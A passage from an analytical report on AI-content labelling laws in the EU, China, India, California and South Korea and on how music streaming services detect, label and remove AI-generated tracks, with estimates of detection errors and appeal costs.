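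| California, platforms | Social, file-sharing and mass messaging platforms and search engines with over 2 million monthly users | Standard provenance data in or attached to a file | Origin shown to users, data not stripped | 1 January 2027 | The same |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Companies that develop or offer AI | Output of generative AI | Notice to users and a mark on the output | 22 January 2026 | 30 million won |

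### The European Union

Under Article 50 of the AI Act, the companies that offer AI systems ("providers") must mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated, and the people and organisations that use these systems professionally ("deployers") must disclose this to the audience.

Providers of systems already on the market have until 2 December 2026 to add the marks, four months after the original deadline of 2 August (Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026)). The EU published the amendment on 24 July, nine days before the original deadline (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026)). Deepfakes generated before 2 August do not have to be labelled retroactively, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*.

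The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) state that a platform that only carries other people's content is neither a provider nor a deployer. They encourage such platforms, but do not require them, to preserve marks and help people recognise AI content. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the AI Act differently. Platforms that offer their own generators, such as YouTube and Instagram, are providers of those tools and must mark the tools' output.

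Many uploaders have no duty either, because the guidelines exempt individuals who make deepfakes in a purely personal capacity, even if they post them on social media. The exemption was narrower in the May draft and, according to Conventus Law, would not have covered someone who posted a deepfake of a local mayor to criticise his policies. Anyone who regularly earns money from an activity counts as a professional, which would include most people who earn royalties from AI songs they upload.

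Whether AI music needs a label depends largely on what counts as a deepfake. The European Commission includes realistic images of people who don't exist but plausibly could, so The Velvet Sundown's photographs of its four imaginary members would probably need a label if the band released them now. The Commission's examples also include AI music in the style of an existing artist. This is treated as a creative work under a lighter rule, which still requires the maker to disclose the AI, but in a way that doesn't hamper people's enjoyment of the work. Spotify's AI Credits might not be enough, because listeners have to open the song credits to find them and the law requires clear information at the first exposure. It is less certain whether an ordinary Suno song with an invented singer is a deepfake. A realistic invented voice could fit the Commission's wide reading of "existing" persons, but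 the listed examples don't settle the question.

The duty to label AI-generated text covers only text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, so most books are exempt. A romance novel written entirely by AI, for example, needs no visible label. Even a newspaper article doesn't need one if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

The Commission also published a voluntary code of practice on 10 June 2026 (European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026)). Independent experts wrote the code, which has one section for providers and one for deployers. Companies can use it to show that they comply with Article 50. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) notes that the final version drops some of the first draft's prescriptions but goes into more detail on technical requirements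 and label design. The code includes another request that platforms preserve metadata. Neither the Act nor the code clearly settles who is liable if someone strips a well-made mark from a deepfake and spreads the copy, a problem raised in Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content*.

The DSA goes further for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including YouTube, Instagram, TikTok and Amazon's shop. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, such as harm to elections. Article 35 lists possible measures, including prominently marking deepfakes and giving users a way to flag them. A platform can argue that another measure deals with the risk, so one unlabelled video isn't automatically a violation. But a platform that ignored deepfakes would risk a fine, and the maximum is twice the AI Act's percentage. Tidal and Deezer are much too small for these duties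 to apply.

### China

China's Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content impose duties at each step from the generator to the audience. The generator must add a visible or audible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata. According to Loeb & Loeb's *China's AI Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025), app stores must ask whether an app offers generative AI and check its labelling materials, and users must declare any AI content they publish.

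Platforms then sort content into three grades:

- Confirmed: the metadata contain a hidden AI label.
- Possible: the metadata contain no such label, but the user declares the content to be AI-generated.
- Suspected: there is no hidden label or declaration, but the platform finds a visible label or other traces of AI.

The word "possible" seems odd for a video whose maker says it is AI-generated. Under these grades, a metadata tag counts as stronger evidence than a person's statement. That makes some sense if people might pass off real footage as AI-generated, but a tag can also be false.

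Platforms must write the grade into the file's metadata, along with the platform's name or a content number, according to Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content*. If the metadata survive the download, a second platform can read the first one's finding. But most of the networks that Rijsbosch and colleagues tested discarded the metadata they received.

The "suspected" grade matters most for enforcement because it covers people who don't disclose their use of AI and leave no metadata. It also lets platforms express doubt, which a plain "AI" badge does not. But it depends on a detector, and a human creator who is labelled by mistake may lose viewers even if the label says only "suspected".

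When the Measures took effect, Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, required creators to declare AI-generated content and used its own detection where they did not (Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025)). The Measures set no fine of their own. Authorities punish violations under existing laws and regulations, according to Global Times' *China releases notice requiring AI-generated content be properly labelled*.

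### India

India amended its rules for online intermediaries on 10 February 2026 and gave them ten days to comply, according to Mondaq's *MeitY Notifies the IT Amendment Rules 2026*. Large social platforms must ask users whether an upload is synthetic, use "appropriate technical measures" to verify the answer, and label synthetic content (Chambers and Partners' *Government Notifies Information Technology Amendment Rules 2026*).

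India now requires platforms to check what uploaders declare, and YouTube already does roughly the same by choice. The rules don't require a particular method, and "appropriate" could mean reading metadata, running a detector or both. With today's detectors, the choice of method greatly affects how many human creators are wrongly labelled.

India's new rules prohibit tools that make synthetic content from letting users remove the label or the permanent metadata. Google's worldwide decision in August to let people remove its visible watermark would be hard to reconcile with this if the option is available in India and nothing else there serves as the label.

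A platform that fails to meet these duties risks losing its immunity from liability for what users post, which Section 79 of India's Information Technology Act gives to intermediaries. Losing that immunity could cost the platform far more than a fixed fine, because it could become liable for users' illegal content, but it could also cost nothing if nobody sues.

### California

California's AI Transparency Act began in 2024 as SB 942, which imposed duties only on providers of AI generators. A second law, AB 853, postponed the act's start from 1 January to 2 August 2026 and extended it to platforms (Morgan Lewis, *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative*, 2026). Two further amendments, SB 1000 and AB 2713, became law on 30 September.

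SB 1000 removed the threshold of one million monthly users, so providers of even small public generators now have to comply (Morrison Foerster, *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements*, 2026). They have to put a hidden disclosure into images, video and audio, naming the company, the system and its version, and the time of creation. Text is exempt. Minor edits such as cropping, resizing and colour changes don't trigger the duty. If platforms had made the same distinction in 2024, photographers would have had less trouble with Meta's "Made with AI" label.

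SB 1000 also requires the company behind each generator to offer a free tool that checks whether content came from its system, available through a programming interface as well as a website, according to the text on CalMatters. A streaming service could then, in principle, send incoming songs to Suno's checker automatically. Companies may limit access for security or to prevent misuse, so they could still argue that tens of thousands of queries a day are too many.

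From 1 January 2027, large platforms must check the content they distribute for provenance data. The current wording, printed in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), requires an interface that "reliably indicates" whether such data identify a file as AI-generated, substantially altered by AI, or captured by a device such as a camera. Users must be able to inspect the data on the platform, through a link, or by downloading them. Platforms may not knowingly remove the data if it is technically feasible to keep them.

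California will soon require platforms to read provenance data, but only in a format that follows a widely adopted specification from an established standards body. Content Credentials clearly qualify. A company's private watermark probably doesn't, although watermarks usually survive and Content Credentials are the kind of mark that disappears most easily. Platforms also don't have to run detectors, so they can leave a file unlabelled if it arrives without provenance data.

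The law may not cover music services. It covers social media, file-sharing and mass messaging platforms and search engines, but doesn't mention streaming services. YouTube is almost certainly covered as a social platform, but Spotify could argue that it isn't one.

From 2027, sites that offer AI models for download also may not distribute systems that fail to add the required disclosures, according to AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025). This is one of the few attempts to regulate open models such as ACE-Step, although it does not affect copies people already have. The EU's guidelines, by contrast, apply Article 50 to open-source systems but not to a model released only as a component.

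The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. One continuing violation would cost about $1.8 million in a year, which is little for a company the size of Meta. If a court counted every unlabelled post as a violation, 1,000 posts would cost $5 million a day. The EU's ceiling is 3% of turnover, or €3 billion for a company with a turnover of €100 billion.

### South Korea, and one file under five laws

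South Korea's AI Basic Act applies to companies that develop AI or offer products based on it. They must tell users in advance that a service uses generative AI and mark its output, with a clearer notice for realistic imitations. Musicians who only use such a product and platforms that only host their songs have no labelling duty. The maximum fine is about $20,000, and the government promised at least a year without fines after the law took effect in January 2026.

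The table shows what the laws aimed specifically at AI content require a large social network to do when somebody uploads a realistic AI video that the network did not help make.

| What reaches the platform | EU AI Act | China | India | California, from 2027 | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata intact | Nothing, but keeping them is encouraged | Label as AI | Label as AI | Show the origin and keep the data | Nothing |
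| No metadata, uploader declares AI | Nothing | Label as possible AI | Label as AI | Nothing | Nothing |
| No metadata, uploader says nothing | Nothing | Label as suspected AI if it finds traces | Label as AI if its check finds out | Nothing | Nothing |

Videos from uploaders who want to hide AI use will usually fall in the bottom row, where only China and India require the platform to do anything. In Europe, the DSA may require a very large platform to act if such videos create a systemic risk, but it doesn't require a label on each one.

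### Taking content down is a different duty

Some laws mentioned alongside labelling rules require removal instead. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 gives platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image published without the consent of the person shown, once that person makes a valid request. It covers both real and AI-generated images. Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a procedure for these requests, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces the law. Labelling an image as AI-generated doesn't exempt a platform from removing it, because the harm doesn't depend on viewers believing the image is real.

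India's amendments combine both types of duty, so the two are easy to confuse. Hairsine (2026) reported in *India tightens AI rules for social media platforms* that platforms have three hours to remove unlawful material when the authorities request it. That deadline doesn't apply to a lawful AI song that merely lacks a label.

Labelling a video requires a platform to know how it was made, but removing an intimate image under the Take It Down Act requires it to know whom the image shows and whether that person agreed, neither of which can be established from provenance metadata.

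### Enforcement so far

Most labelling duties are too new to have much of an enforcement record. The EU's AI Office and national authorities began enforcing Article 50 on 2 August 2026 (Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026)), and older generators didn't have to comply until 2 December. California's platform duties haven't started, and South Korea's promised grace period has weeks left.

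Compliance studies can help regulators decide where to look. They could investigate Luma, for example, because Rijsbosch and colleagues could find no machine-readable signal in its files in September. If Luma's system was on the market before August, this wasn't yet a violation in Europe. The same result today probably would be, unless Luma uses a mark that the researchers couldn't detect. Regulators could also challenge Meta AI's unsigned tag, since the EU requires marks to be "robust" as far as is technically feasible.

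The same study suggests that platforms aren't ready for California's law. They missed about a quarter of the signed uploads, and the law requires an interface that works "reliably", though it doesn't give a percentage. Labels that appear only in an expandable description may also fall short, because the information has to be clearly and conspicuously available. Platforms will have difficulty arguing that keeping provenance data isn't feasible, because TikTok already adds new Content Credentials to posts it has labelled.

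In California, only the state's attorney general, city attorneys and county counsel can sue over a missing label, not users, so enforcement will depend on how many cases those offices choose to bring. SB 1000 also stops any earlier lawsuit over conduct that the revised act allows.

Two of California's 2024 laws on election deepfakes have been held up by litigation, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026). One of them required large platforms to remove or label deceptive content, but in August 2025 a federal judge found that Section 230 overrode it. Section 230's immunity for platforms can therefore still override a new labelling duty.

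### Objections and legislators' replies

X challenged the election law as a violation of the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to silence it (Pillsbury's *New California AI Laws*). The transparency act should be easier to defend because it requires a platform to pass on a statement already in the file, whereas the election law required it to judge whether a video was deceptive, which is often a political question. US courts generally give the government more freedom to make businesses disclose plain facts than express contested opinions. A platform could still object to having to display claims it can't verify.

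Over-removal is a more serious concern in India. According to Outlook Business' *Meity Notifies IT Rules to Curb Deepfakes and AI-Generated Content*, a platform that takes down content under the rules keeps its immunity, but one that leaves unlawful content up may lose it. Platforms have three hours to decide, so the safe choice is to remove anything doubtful, as it is for a distributor facing copyright claims. The government responded to criticism of its draft by excluding routine and good-faith uses of AI, which reduces the number of harmless posts at risk but doesn't change the incentive for posts the rules still cover.

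Disability Rights California told lawmakers that some people with conditions such as ALS speak through AI voice tools, so an AI label would present their own words as synthetic and might reveal their disability. The bill's author, Senator Josh Becker, first proposed that the hidden data identify assistive tools, which arguably made the privacy problem worse. The final law exempts such tools until 2029 and fines companies $50,000 for falsely claiming the exemption.

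The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that screenshots and compression can strip watermarks relatively easily, and that people can fake them. The first claim is truer of metadata than of the best current watermarks. SB 1000 nevertheless requires disclosures that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", though only "to the extent it is technically feasible". This qualification lets the standard rise as the technology improves, but it also lets any generator's developer argue that a more durable disclosure isn't feasible, which a regulator would need expert evidence to rebut.

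The sharpest disagreement in California was about whether labels should be visible. SB 1000 dropped SB 942's requirement that generators offer users a visible label. Becker argued that visible labels make unlabelled content look authentic and labelled content look suspect, whether or not either is true. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy objected that a visible label is the easiest way for consumers to find out where content came from.

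Becker's worry is reasonable, given how many AI posts go unlabelled, but his amendment won't resolve it. From January, platforms will have to display what the hidden data reveal, so viewers will still see a label on some AI videos and none on others. The platform's interface can at least distinguish a file marked as AI from one with no provenance data, and the law requires it to show whether such data exist. Whether viewers will take "no provenance data" to mean "unknown" rather than "real" depends a lot on how platforms word it.

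## Whether enforcement keeps up with the volume

A labelling rule, whether set by a legislature or a platform, has to work on everything submitted. The larger music services now receive well over 100,000 recordings a day.

### The load

In early 2025, Deezer's new detector was finding about 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. Just over a year later it was finding almost 75,000, according to DIGIT, and Wendel reported nearly 90,000 in October 2026. RTL had already used the 90,000 figure in the headline of its July interview with Deezer's chief executive, so either the growth has slowed or Deezer hasn't updated the figure.

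Houghton gives similar numbers for Tidal, and Barmack (2026), in *Apple Music’s Big AI Test*, repeats Apple's.

| Service | Fully AI-generated share of deliveries | Tracks a day | Share of listening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer | Over 50% on peak days | Nearly 90,000 | 1–3%, much of it fraudulent |
| Tidal | 43% over 90 days, over 60% on 6 November | 80,000–85,000 expected rejections | Not published, but 96% of tagged tracks had no plays in three months |
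| Apple Music | About a third | Not published | Under 0.5% |

These are probably mostly the same songs, since distributors send each release to many services at once. That would explain why Deezer and Tidal get such similar daily numbers even though they use different detectors. Apple's share is lower partly because the figure dates from April.

If the 80,000 to 85,000 AI tracks Tidal reports are 43% of deliveries, it receives about 190,000 recordings a day, of which about 110,000 pass as human. The 60% peak could mean that AI deliveries doubled to 165,000 that day, or that human deliveries fell by half.

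All these numbers include only what the detectors found. If Tidal's detector misses 1% of AI tracks, about 830 a day go undetected. If it misses 10%, more than 9,000 do.

### Few plays, many libraries

Listeners play very little of this music. The highest figure Deezer has given for fraud is 85% of AI streams. At that rate, genuine plays of AI tracks make up between 0.15% and 0.45% of all streams, which is consistent with Apple's figure of under 0.5%. *TIDAL Fully Bans AI-Generated Music* (Resnikoff, 2026) cites a comparison by the trade site Digital Music News that found largely similar consumption on Deezer, Apple Music, Tencent Music and Spotify.

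DIGIT cites research by CISAC, the international confederation of songwriters' royalty societies, which expects generative AI music to bring in around 20% of streaming platforms' revenue by 2028. This widely quoted forecast looks much too high because, if revenue follows listening, genuine plays of AI music would have to grow about fortyfold in two years to reach it.

A small share of listening can still reach a lot of people, though. Deezer found at least one fully AI-generated track in the libraries of 57% of the people who joined from other services in October. Suppose each track in a library has an independent 0.5% chance of being AI. A library of n tracks then contains at least one with probability

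1 − 0.995ⁿ,

which reaches 57% at about 168 tracks, a modest collection. In reality the AI tracks are probably bunched together in the libraries of people who like a particular mood or genre, so it would take larger collections to produce the same 57%.

Whether enforcement keeps up therefore depends on whether one counts tracks or plays. A service could miss thousands of AI tracks a day with little effect on listeners, because hardly anyone plays them. It could also catch 99% of them and still fail most of its listeners, if the remaining 1% included the few songs that became popular.

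### The leaked report

*The Guardian* obtained an internal report by one of the three major record companies and described it on 7 December 2026. According to *Leaked Label Report Exposes Unlabeled AI Music on Streamers* (Houghton, 2026), AI-generated tracks with millions of plays were streaming without an AI label on Spotify, Apple Music, YouTube, Deezer and Tidal. The same release could be labelled on one service but not on another. The examples include the catalogues of two well-known AI acts, Sienna Rose and Enlly Blue. The report rated Deezer the most consistent.

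Music Business Worldwide's *label the slop* gives an earlier example. The writer looked up a song by an act called Sunlashed after hearing it in a British clothes shop. Deezer had tagged it as AI-generated, while Spotify, Apple Music and Amazon Music showed no label.

The newspaper sent the services specific tracks and artist pages. Their responses were quite different:

| Service | Response |
|---|---|
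| Spotify | Says it is becoming more transparent, doesn't promote AI-generated music and labels AI Personas only if listeners might take them for humans. The AI artists presenting themselves as human were still unlabelled at publication. |
| Apple Music | Is asking the labels and distributors concerned to review the tracks and confirm them by adding AI tags. |
| YouTube | Updated the tracks. Says all uploads must follow its guidelines, however people made them. |
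| Deezer | Says some uploaders use special tools to remove the traces of AI, and that a future update would probably catch these cases. |
| Tidal | Did not respond. |

Accounts of Apple's response conflict. Anadolu Ajansı's *The Guardian*, a Turkish news agency's summary of the same investigation, reports that Apple did not say whether it would label the tracks. Apple may have answered late, or the agency may have meant only that Apple did not promise to apply labels itself. The procedure Houghton describes does leave the final step to the company that delivered the song, so the track could stay unlabelled if that distributor ignores the message.

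In its response, as Houghton paraphrases it, Spotify also claims more than its published policy states. That policy keeps AI Personas out of recommendations, along with what Spotify considers slop and spam. It doesn't cover a fully AI-generated song that people enjoy and that is released under its maker's real name. Spotify again cited its old count of 75 million removed spam tracks.

*The Guardian* did not say whether the record company behind the leaked report was Universal, Sony or Warner. All three have a financial interest in stricter treatment of AI music. Neither account of the report says how many songs were involved, how the company chose them, when it checked them or how it decided that AI had made them. If the company used a detector, some of the "unlabelled AI songs" could have been made by humans. If it looked for popular AI songs without labels, its findings can't show how often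 labels are missing. The September audit of social platforms, by contrast, used files that the researchers had generated themselves, so their origin was certain.

Deezer's top rating is still plausible, but it may have more to do with labeling policy than with detection technology. Deezer labels whatever AI-generated music its detector finds, so a missing label there is probably a detection failure. Spotify doesn't label whole tracks as AI-generated, so a missing label there could be ordinary policy. Apple had promised a visible label, but not until late 2026.

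The examples are still embarrassing for Spotify, because the volume of uploads can't explain them. Volume is a good reason for overlooking a song that nobody plays, but not an artist with millions of plays whom a newspaper has just pointed out. There may be a better reason, perhaps that reviewers were still investigating, but Spotify didn't give one.

### Wrong flags in the catalogue

Stricter automatic enforcement would catch more of these songs and also hit more human musicians. Tidal has published enough to estimate how many.

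Tidal is about to delete the 27 million tracks tagged as AI-generated (6.3% of its catalogue), including any human recordings tagged by mistake. The catalogue has about 400 million human recordings, so a false positive rate of 0.02%, the maximum Ircam Amplify gives, would mean about 80,000 wrong tags. A rate of 1% would mean about 4 million.

| False positive rate | Human recordings wrongly tagged in the catalogue | Share of the 27 million tags | Human recordings wrongly flagged per day | Per year |
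|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 80,000 | 0.3% | 22 | 8,000 |
| 1% | 4 million | 15% | 1,100 | 400,000 |

The table stops at 1%, but Ircam Amplify's detector wrongly flagged 9% of human clips in the independent test by Liu and colleagues. At that rate, Tidal would have tagged about 40 million human recordings, more than it has tagged altogether. Even if every tag were a mistake, the rate could not exceed 6.3%. So, assuming Tidal scanned its whole catalogue, the detector's false-positive rate must be lower there than on the researchers' ten-second clips, but the catalogue figures aren't enough to work out how much lower.

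With a 1% false positive rate, 15% of the AI tags in the catalogue would be wrong, but only about 1.3% of those on new deliveries (1,100 out of 82,500). The detector is equally good in both cases, but AI tracks make up 43% of new deliveries and only a small part of the existing catalogue, so a tag on a new upload is more likely to be right. The growing share of AI music therefore makes automatic screening of new uploads more reliable, and most of the risk of wrong tags comes from scanning old recordings.

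A service can make that sweep safer with very little work by exempting recordings it received before usable music generators existed, since those generators can't have made them. Tidal could exempt all of these, even if its detector flags them. The service has to use its own record of when each recording arrived, because an uploader can give a new song any "original release date".

*False Positives from AI Detection Tools Threaten the Indie Musicians* (Boisvert, 2026) relays reports that tools such as SubmitHub and ACRCloud wrongly flag human songs, including electronic tracks from the 1980s. Drum machines, sequencers and altered vocals seem to trigger these errors, and darkwave and post-punk are among the genres affected. Deezer and Tidal use other detectors, and Boisvert gives no error rates. But even a very good detector could affect some musicians much more than others. If it wrongly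 flagged 0.02% of human music on average, and all the errors fell on 5% of that music, the rate for those musicians would be 0.4%. Someone who makes every track with the same synthesizers could have a whole catalogue flagged.

A musician may also face the same error on several services if they share a detector. Ircam Amplify's chief executive wants distributors and labels to use the same detector that platforms use, and Deezer licenses its own. A shared detector would remove many of the inconsistencies in the leaked report, because a song would get the same result everywhere. But if one distributor refused a musician because of a wrong result, trying another wouldn't help.

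### What appeals would cost

No streaming service has published how many people appeal against an AI label or removal, how many succeed or what the reviews cost. If a reviewer costs €25 an hour and needs half an hour to listen to a track and look at the evidence, each appeal would cost roughly €12.50.

If every wrongly flagged musician appealed, the 22 daily mistakes at a 0.02% error rate would cost about €100,000 a year. The 1,100 daily mistakes at 1% would cost about €5 million a year and require nearly 70 full-time reviewers. For the existing catalogue, there would be a one-off cost of €1 million at the lower rate or €50 million at the higher one. These are probably overestimates, since one review can settle a whole album and many musicians will never notice the flag.

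But people who did upload AI tracks can appeal too. If just 1% of them did, Tidal would get about 825 unjustified appeals a day, costing another €3.8 million a year. With the better detector, reviewers would then see about 37 unjustified appeals for every justified one. They could easily start rejecting appeals by habit, which would hurt honest musicians most.

Services also have little commercial reason to review them carefully. At €0.004 a play, a track needs 3,125 plays to cover the cost of its review, and most recordings on a big service probably get fewer than that in a year. A service considering only its own finances would let the removal stand, as a distributor facing copyright claims does.

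A fee that a service could refund to people who win would discourage frivolous appeals, but also some musicians with little money and a good case. Asking for project files or separate recordings of each instrument is fairer to people who still have them, but it can't help much with a recording made on a phone. Suno and similar services may also let users export separate parts, so such files don't prove that a person made the music.

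### What gets cheaper with scale

Screening for known generators scales well. At an assumed one cent per track, checking all of Tidal's deliveries would cost about €1,900 a day. Much of the AI-generated music also seems to come from one company, Suno, which makes screening easier.

Software can also rescan old uploads and catch songs it missed, although people may have already heard them. Wendel reports that Deezer found more than 42 million AI tracks between January 2025 and August 2026. The daily upload rates Deezer announced over that period account for only about 32 million. Some of the other 10 million were probably in the catalogue before the detector started, and an improved version may have found others that an earlier one missed.

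Human review scales if a service limits it to the artists people hear. Spotify is doing this with its AI Persona badge, starting with artists above unpublished audience thresholds. It says this covers "the vast majority of artist profiles that users visit".

That is possible because attention is so unevenly distributed. As an illustration, suppose a service has 10 million artist profiles, and the artist in nth place gets 1/n as many visits as the artist in first place. The top k profiles out of N then receive a share of

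H(k)/H(N), where H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.58.

The top 100,000 profiles, 1% of the total, receive 12.1/16.7, or about 72%, of visits. The top million receive 86%. At five minutes a profile, five people could review the top 100,000 in a year, while reviewing all 10 million in that time would take about 490 people. Spotify's real audience is apparently even more concentrated, since Spotify says verified artists make up over 99% of the artists listeners actively search for.

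Human review is also most needed for the most popular recordings, because automatic flags are least reliable there. If 50 of 10,000 popular recordings were fully AI-generated, roughly AI's share of listening at Apple, a detector that caught all 50 and had a 1% false positive rate would also flag about 100 human recordings. Two out of three flags would be wrong. A person can check the 150 flagged recordings in a couple of weeks.

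An audience threshold leaves out millions of small profiles, the kind a fraudster would want to use. Michael Smith spread his fake plays so widely that hardly any of his invented artists would have reached such a threshold. Thresholds protect listeners from being misled but do little to protect the royalty pool, which requires checks on plays. Spotify plans to let listeners report suspected AI Personas, but most reports will also concern artists many people have come across.

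### What doesn't

Four things remain difficult however much computing power a service buys.

Partial AI use is the most basic of these problems, because often only the uploader knows how the song was made. Tidal and YouTube avoid much of the work of assessing it by applying their harshest rules only to fully AI-generated tracks, but they still have to decide what counts as "fully".

Altered files are a growing problem if Deezer's explanation for its missing labels is right. Researchers had already shown that a simple change of pitch could defeat a published detector, and uploaders now apparently have tools built to evade detection. Once one person works out how to remove the traces of AI generation, anyone with the resulting tool can do it with a click. If 1% of Deezer's AI uploads went through such a tool and Deezer took a month to update its detector, about 27,000 tracks would get past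 it during that month.

New generators cause a similar delay. Deezer's researchers acknowledged that their tool could detect songs only from certain generators (Michigan Public, 2025). Retraining is quick once there are example songs, but someone first has to notice that the new generator exists. No one may ever notice a private model that one fraudster runs at home.

Human judgement is the last of them, and the other three all increase the demand for it, because an automatic system should pass mixed songs, suspicious edits and unfamiliar sounds on to a person. If 1% of Tidal's deliveries needed half an hour of review each, that would be 1,900 recordings and 950 hours of work a day, or about 120 full-time reviewers. A company of Spotify's size could afford this, but for Tidal it would be a serious expense, which makes it tempting to let the software decide.

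### Too permissive or too harsh

Ed Newton-Rex, a former technology executive who campaigns for stronger copyright protection, told *The Guardian* that platforms are taking a "very permissive" approach. He thinks they still rely too much on uploaders to disclose AI use. Jamie Njoku-Goodwin, who used to run the industry body UK Music, rejected the idea that AI music is too hard to police, pointing to measures at Deezer, Tidal and YouTube. Houghton credits Deezer with stripping AI music of royalties, but the company withholds them only for manipulated streams.

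Newton-Rex's criticism is well founded for Spotify and, until its new rules take full effect, for Apple. Both have or use detectors, but listeners mostly see only what somebody chose to declare. The leaked report has gaps, but it names artists who seem to have faced no consequences for not disclosing their use of AI. His criticism applies much less to Deezer and Tidal, which don't wait for a declaration. Their missing labels are more likely to result from the limits of detection.

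The opposite worry is that stricter enforcement will hurt people who did nothing wrong. Boisvert writes that false positives could get independent artists removed from streaming services and ruin their reputations, and concludes that detectors often do more harm than good. Her evidence falls well short of that conclusion, because she counts neither the musicians affected nor the AI tracks that the tools correctly caught. The October takedowns at DistroKid seem to have been copyright disputes, though Gouveia blamed them on detection software.

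There is better public evidence of undetected AI songs than of wrongly removed human ones, partly because the AI songs are easier to find. A journalist can look up a famous AI act on five services in ten minutes, but finding a wrongly flagged musician with 40 listeners is much harder. Also, no large streaming service has yet removed music solely because a detector judged it fully AI-generated, though Tidal will start doing so when its ban begins on 9 December. I expect more wrongful removals to surface in the following months even if the detector is as accurate as its maker claims, because a 0.02% error rate across a very large number of songs would still affect many musicians.

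The services could settle most of this disagreement with data they already have. The easiest figure to produce is a detector's false positive rate on recordings they received before music generators existed. Out of 10,000 such recordings, a detector that meets Ircam Amplify's claim should flag about two, and one with a 1% false positive rate should flag about 100. Each service has millions of these recordings, so it could also publish the rate for each genre, which would show whether detectors wrongly flag electronic musicians more often.

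The most useful number for assessing Newton-Rex's charge would be the share of AI music plays that carried a label at the time. An outside auditor could estimate it by drawing a random sample of plays and investigating the songs behind them, including the unlabelled ones. Counting plays would weight an unlabelled hit by its audience and keep millions of unheard tracks from dominating the result. The auditor could also use ISRCs to look up the same recordings on every service and measure how often services label them differently, adding a rate to the leaked report's examples.

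The success rate of appeals would provide a further check. In the example above, with 825 unjustified appeals a day, perfectly fair reviewers would uphold about 3% of all appeals if the false positive rate were 0.02%, and 57% if it were 1%. A low success rate would support stricter enforcement, but only if someone independent had reviewed a sample of the rejected appeals, because careless reviewing would also produce a low rate.
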